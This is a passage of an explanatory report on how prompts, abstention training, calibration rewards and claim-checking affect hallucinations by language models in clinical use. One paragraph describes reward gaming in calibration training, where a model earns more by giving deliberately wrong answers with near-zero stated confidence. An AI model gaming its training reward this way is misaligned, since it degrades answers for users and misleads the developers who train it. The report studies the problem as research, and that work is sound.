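| DeepSeek V3.2: myeloma recognised, same cases | 45% | 55% |

DeepSeek did better than ChatGPT when the prompt contained only the complaint, but worse when it also included the questionnaire. A hospital that compared the two using only one-sentence complaints would have picked DeepSeek, even though it makes less use of a full history.

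For myeloma, a blood cancer that can cause back pain, the questionnaire added only one or two correctly recognised cases out of 20 for each model. Most back pain has a more common cause, so a diagnosis that misses myeloma is typical of the errors that readers would find plausible. The questionnaire's seven headings don't include blood tests, which doctors need to diagnose myeloma, so even 33 facts may have left out the one needed to recognise it. The specialist role could also have biased the models towards muscle and bone disorders, but Ma and colleagues didn't test the prompt without that role.

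In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, models invented findings in 81% of scan assessments without a description of the patient's clinical situation and in 67% with one. (The paper also gives the first figure as 83.5%, but its counts of 1,026 out of 1,260 come to 81.4%.) A description of the symptoms indicates which findings are likely, so a model may guess better without examining the scan any more closely.

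A prompt can also supply general knowledge. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a system that checked 213 prescriptions with and without information from the drugs' labels. The label information reduced the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 to 10. Without it, wrong dosing advice was the most common error. Eight of the ten cases with label information involved drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. For one prescription, the hallucination appeared only when the system had the label information.

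### What limits prompting for each kind of error

An unsupported explanation often starts when the user wrongly believes the model has some evidence, such as a scan that failed to upload. A user who noticed the failure could tell the model, but would more likely upload the scan again. A hospital could add an instruction to every request, such as "If no scan is attached, say so", so that nobody has to notice the failure. It would have to test the wording first, because telling models to rely on the visual evidence made most of them invent findings more often when there was no image. The instruction also wouldn't catch a scan from the wrong patient, because it only covers missing scans.

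A coherent false account is hard to catch because the check usually comes from the same model and the same documents as the account. A second look can still help if the model has knowledge that it failed to use, as GPT-4 did in the snowballing experiment. But suppose the software gave the model the order for the tablet and left out the pharmacist's note. The model could reread everything it had and find that the dates, the drug and the faint all agreed. Asking "Are you sure?" would at best make it hesitate, because it could not correct the account without the note.

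To avoid a typical-case answer, somebody has to supply the deciding detail and the model has to use it. The insulin trial shows how much supplying the detail can achieve, but GPT-5.3's errors on cervical screening show that a model can fail to use a detail even when it is in plain view. The same applies to values. A prompt can include what the woman told the nurse about avoiding another hospital stay, but the advice changes only if the model gives her wish enough weight.

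Prompts clearly reduce errors, by half or more in several of these trials. The warning about inaccurate information cut GPT-5's error rate from 65% to 8%, and mentioning recent insulin reduced the failure rate in four models from at least 34% to almost zero. Better wording was enough for GPT-5 because the warning led it to use knowledge it already had. Wording alone could not have fixed the insulin errors, because the models had no information about when the child last had insulin until the parent provided it.

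## Trials of remedies other than prompts

Developers can change the model itself, not just the prompt, by retraining it to decline to answer more readily or to report its confidence more accurately. Hospitals and law firms usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change which documents it receives and run checks on its answers before anyone reads them.

### Training models to decline

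Ahmed and colleagues devised a two-stage training method that targets a simple form of unsupported explanation, in which a model answers questions about an image that is blank or wrong. In the first stage, which uses no answers, the component that passes image information to the language part of the model learns to match each question with its own image. In the second, the language part receives each training question four times: with the right image, with a black one, with a different image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and with an image from an unrelated field. It learns to answer when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases.

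The researchers trained ten models, three of them more than once, and tested the 15 trained versions on 1,000 new questions. Before this training, the models answered as if an invalid image were valid 45% to 88% of the time. After it, they did so 3% to 18% of the time. The table gives the average of four training runs for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Error | Before training | After training |
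|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From an unrelated field | Answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field | Answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The main drawback is false abstention, which ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. In one run of another model it reached 44%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 53% to 36%. Runs that declined more often also invented less, so much of the variation comes from how cautious each model happened to become. Developers can adjust this caution after training. The researchers cut one run's false abstentions from 29% to 10% by making a refusal less likely to begin, but its invented answers rose from 6% to 10%.

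General training in refusal did not help. In one comparison, the researchers kept the right images and added unanswerable questions, with a refusal as the correct response. The model then answered 77% of questions with invalid images, up from 45% before any training. After training without any refusals, it answered 96%. When the researchers added only blank images, the model stopped answering questions about blank images but still answered 92% of questions with a wrong image. What the model learned carried over to subjects left out of the training. If text works the same way, a developer who wants a model to ask for a missing kidney result may need training examples with such results removed.

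Ahmed and colleagues also tested their training against prompts and against a separate detector that rejects unsuitable images. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a different set of 500 questions.

| Method | Invalid image, answered anyway | Right image, declined |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45% | 2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 7% | 38% |
| Model first judges whether the image supports the question | 1% | 71% |
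| Separate detector | 6% | 26% |
| Two-stage training, one run | 6% | 29% |

The instruction prevented almost as many invented answers as the training did, so prompting can greatly reduce this error, but it caused more false abstentions than the training. The detector did about as well as the training on both measures, but the model with the detector answered 38% of the questions with valid images correctly, compared with 45% for the trained model and 55% for the model with no remedy.

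Training also made the model less sensitive to wording. An instruction to answer directly raised the untrained model's rate of invented answers from 45% to 90%, but a trained model's rate only from 14% to 16%. This matters for hospital software that requires short answers in a fixed format.

### Training on knowledge and confidence

A model may also never have learned a fact. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method in which the model first answers each training question five times. Questions that it usually gets right count for more in training. If all five answers are wrong, the training answer ends with a marker that means "I don't know". The trained model can therefore give an answer and flag it as doubtful.

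On MedQA, a model with 3 billion parameters got 18.5% of answers right after this training, compared with 20.4% after ordinary training. Of the answers it flagged, 91% were wrong. That sounds impressive, but 81.5% of all its answers were wrong, so flags placed at random would have done nearly as well on this measure. The published rates imply these results for every 100 questions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
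|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 41 | 40 |
| Right | 4 | 15 |

The flag appeared on half of the wrong answers and on only four right ones. But almost three quarters of the unflagged answers were wrong, so a doctor couldn't assume an answer was right because it had no flag.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that score well, can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the formula

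reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After ordinary training, the model got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and the gap was 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. The new reward narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but only part of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions.

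Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that a reward can encourage deliberate errors if it gives the confidence term too much weight relative to correctness. Suppose the confidence term counts three times as much, and a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If it gives its best answer and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero gets a higher reward, about 0. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is higher than the reward for a deliberate error. Tan, Lin and colleagues found this kind of gaming on practical question sets as well as in theory.

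Users also differ in how much certainty they need. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, using the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. An earlier attempt had failed, apparently because the training algorithm rescaled the rewards and erased most of the difference between large and small penalties. In the new trial, changing the target changed the model's behaviour because training had linked the target to the penalties.

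When the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. These averages imply roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones per 100 questions. The model still missed the 90% target. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below target.

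*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. These methods mainly address unsupported answers. The trials used questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a model would flag one false event in a long discharge summary.

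### When extra abstention is worth the cost

The value of extra abstention depends on how often the evidence is missing. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 images a year to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 50 of the files are faulty. Each needless refusal wastes five minutes of a doctor's time, and each invented finding wastes ten hours on average, including the rare cases of serious harm. These stakes are hypothetical, but the error rates are those Ahmed and colleagues measured before and after training.

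| Effect of the training | All 50 files blank | All 50 files from the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| Invented findings avoided | 37 | 7 |
| Time saved | 368 hours | 66 hours |
| Extra needless refusals | 1,214 | 1,214 |
| Time lost | 101 hours | 101 hours |
| Net result | About 270 hours gained | About 35 hours lost |

The training pays off when

f × a × H > (1 − f) × d × R

where f is the share of faulty files, a is the fall in the rate of invented answers, d is the rise in false abstention, H is the cost of an invented finding and R is the cost of a needless refusal. For blank files, an invented finding has to cost at least 2.8 hours to justify the refusals. For files from the wrong patient, it has to cost more than 15 hours, because the training prevents far fewer of those errors. If faulty files were ten times rarer, both thresholds would be about ten times higher.

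Ordinary software could catch blank files and mismatched names without refusing valid scans, so a hospital should probably try that before accepting 1,214 extra refusals.

### Checking claims against sources

Claim-checking software splits an answer into statements that can each be true or false. For example, "She began the tablet on Monday, fainted on Tuesday and stopped the tablet on Wednesday" becomes three claims. The software searches for a passage relevant to each claim, and a model judges whether the passage supports it. The software can then remove, rewrite or flag any unsupported claim. This checks the answer independently, which is necessary when a false account is coherent.

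*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) combined such checks with retrieval. The system first answers from memory and keeps that answer if it rates it as reliable enough. Otherwise, it searches trusted sources and writes a new answer from what it finds. It then checks each claim in that answer and searches the open web if too few are supported. If that also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

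A separate model compared this system's answers with those of the same small Llama model without retrieval, and preferred the system's answers in 50% to 84% of cases, depending on the question set. The 84% comes from only 86 of 150 questions, because the search service's quota ran out. Between 14% and 33% of the claims in the system's factual answers still lacked support in the retrieved documents. Haque and colleagues give no comparable rate for the model without retrieval, so the trial doesn't show how far unsupported claims fell. The system also skips the search when the model is confident, which would let confident errors through.

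*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025. It reports that retrieval cut hallucinations by 30% to 50%, having a model review its own answer cut them by 20% to 35%, and specialised training cut them by 15% to 25%. The review rated only 11 of the studies as high quality and didn't pool the results, because the studies measured different things. These ranges therefore can't show which remedy works best.

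The review's highest figure, 85% to 95% for systems with human review, is also unclear because it appears once as a reduction in hallucinations and once as an accuracy. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, would cut errors by only half. Experiments on readers give reason to doubt that human review would usually catch 85% of plausible errors.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes results from MedROAD V2, an earlier medical records system by the same researcher. Making the system verify generated clinical content by searching the web cut its overall hallucination rate from about 10% to about 3%, but answers took three to five times as long. A doctor writing a discharge summary could accept that delay more easily than one treating an emergency.

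The benefit depended on the type of error. Fabricated citations fell by 85% to 95%, outdated information and errors about guidelines by 60% to 70%, and dosing errors by only 50% to 60%. This may be because a web search can confirm that a paper exists but can't apply a dosing rule to a patient.

### How a real source can mislead

A system can find a real source and still misread it. Two physicians assessed 50 cases from MedROAD V2 and found that 4% of citations were invented or incorrect, while another 7% pointed to the right paper but described it slightly wrongly. Haque and colleagues' system made a similar mistake when a question assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. It found accurate reports of his 2022 victory and confirmed the "second" win without checking the number, although he had won only one at the time. In other cases, it used a figure for the wrong year or misread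 a table.

Checking an output's numbers against the source data can also miss errors. MedROAD V3 produces short alerts about patients at risk and rejects an alert if too many of its numbers are missing from the data supplied. Boulanger points out that an alert can quote every number correctly, draw an unsafe conclusion and still get a perfect score. In one example, the system's fixed backup text passed the check even though it named a blood-pressure trend as a main reason for a high risk score when the trend had lowered the score. An early version of the same filter also rejected correct alerts, partly because it treated digits in a patient's reference code as medical data.

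A source may also be accurate but unsuitable for the patient. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses from a tool used in African primary care. One response flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where that reading can be normal. Checking the warning against a reference range for people at sea level could have made it look correct.

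VeriFact, described in CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, checks AI-written clinical documents against the patient's electronic record instead of general medical knowledge. In the invented hospital case, this check could show that the tablet story was false if the record included the pharmacist's note. It could also show that no measurement supported the stated cause of the faint. But if a doctor had wrongly ordered enoxaparin twice a day, the check would miss the error because the document would match the record.

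### The gap in tests of typical-case answers

None of these trials took a familiar case, changed the deciding detail and measured whether the remedy made the model change its answer. The fall in MedROAD V2's dosing errors is the closest result, but Boulanger doesn't separate patients who need the standard dose from those who don't. The prescription-review trial, in which drug-label information cut hallucinations, also doesn't show how well the system handled unusual patients. Basu and Huynh report that relevant information about rare conditions can be hard to retrieve, so retrieval may help least when the typical answer is wrong.

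Rewarding calibrated confidence, like ordinary training, does little to make a model learn rare exceptions. If the standard dose is right for 90% of patients, a model that recommends it to everyone with 90% confidence scores an average of 0.81 under Damani and colleagues' formula, compared with 1 for a model that is always right and fully confident. If the standard dose is right for 98% of patients, recommending it to everyone with 98% confidence scores 0.96.

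The trials also didn't test typical value judgments, such as the advice to readmit the woman at once. Reinforcement learning of this kind requires a right answer for scoring, but reasonable doctors may disagree about readmission. Researchers could instead write pairs of cases that differ only in what the patient wants, then measure whether training makes the recommendation follow that wish. They would also need control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail.
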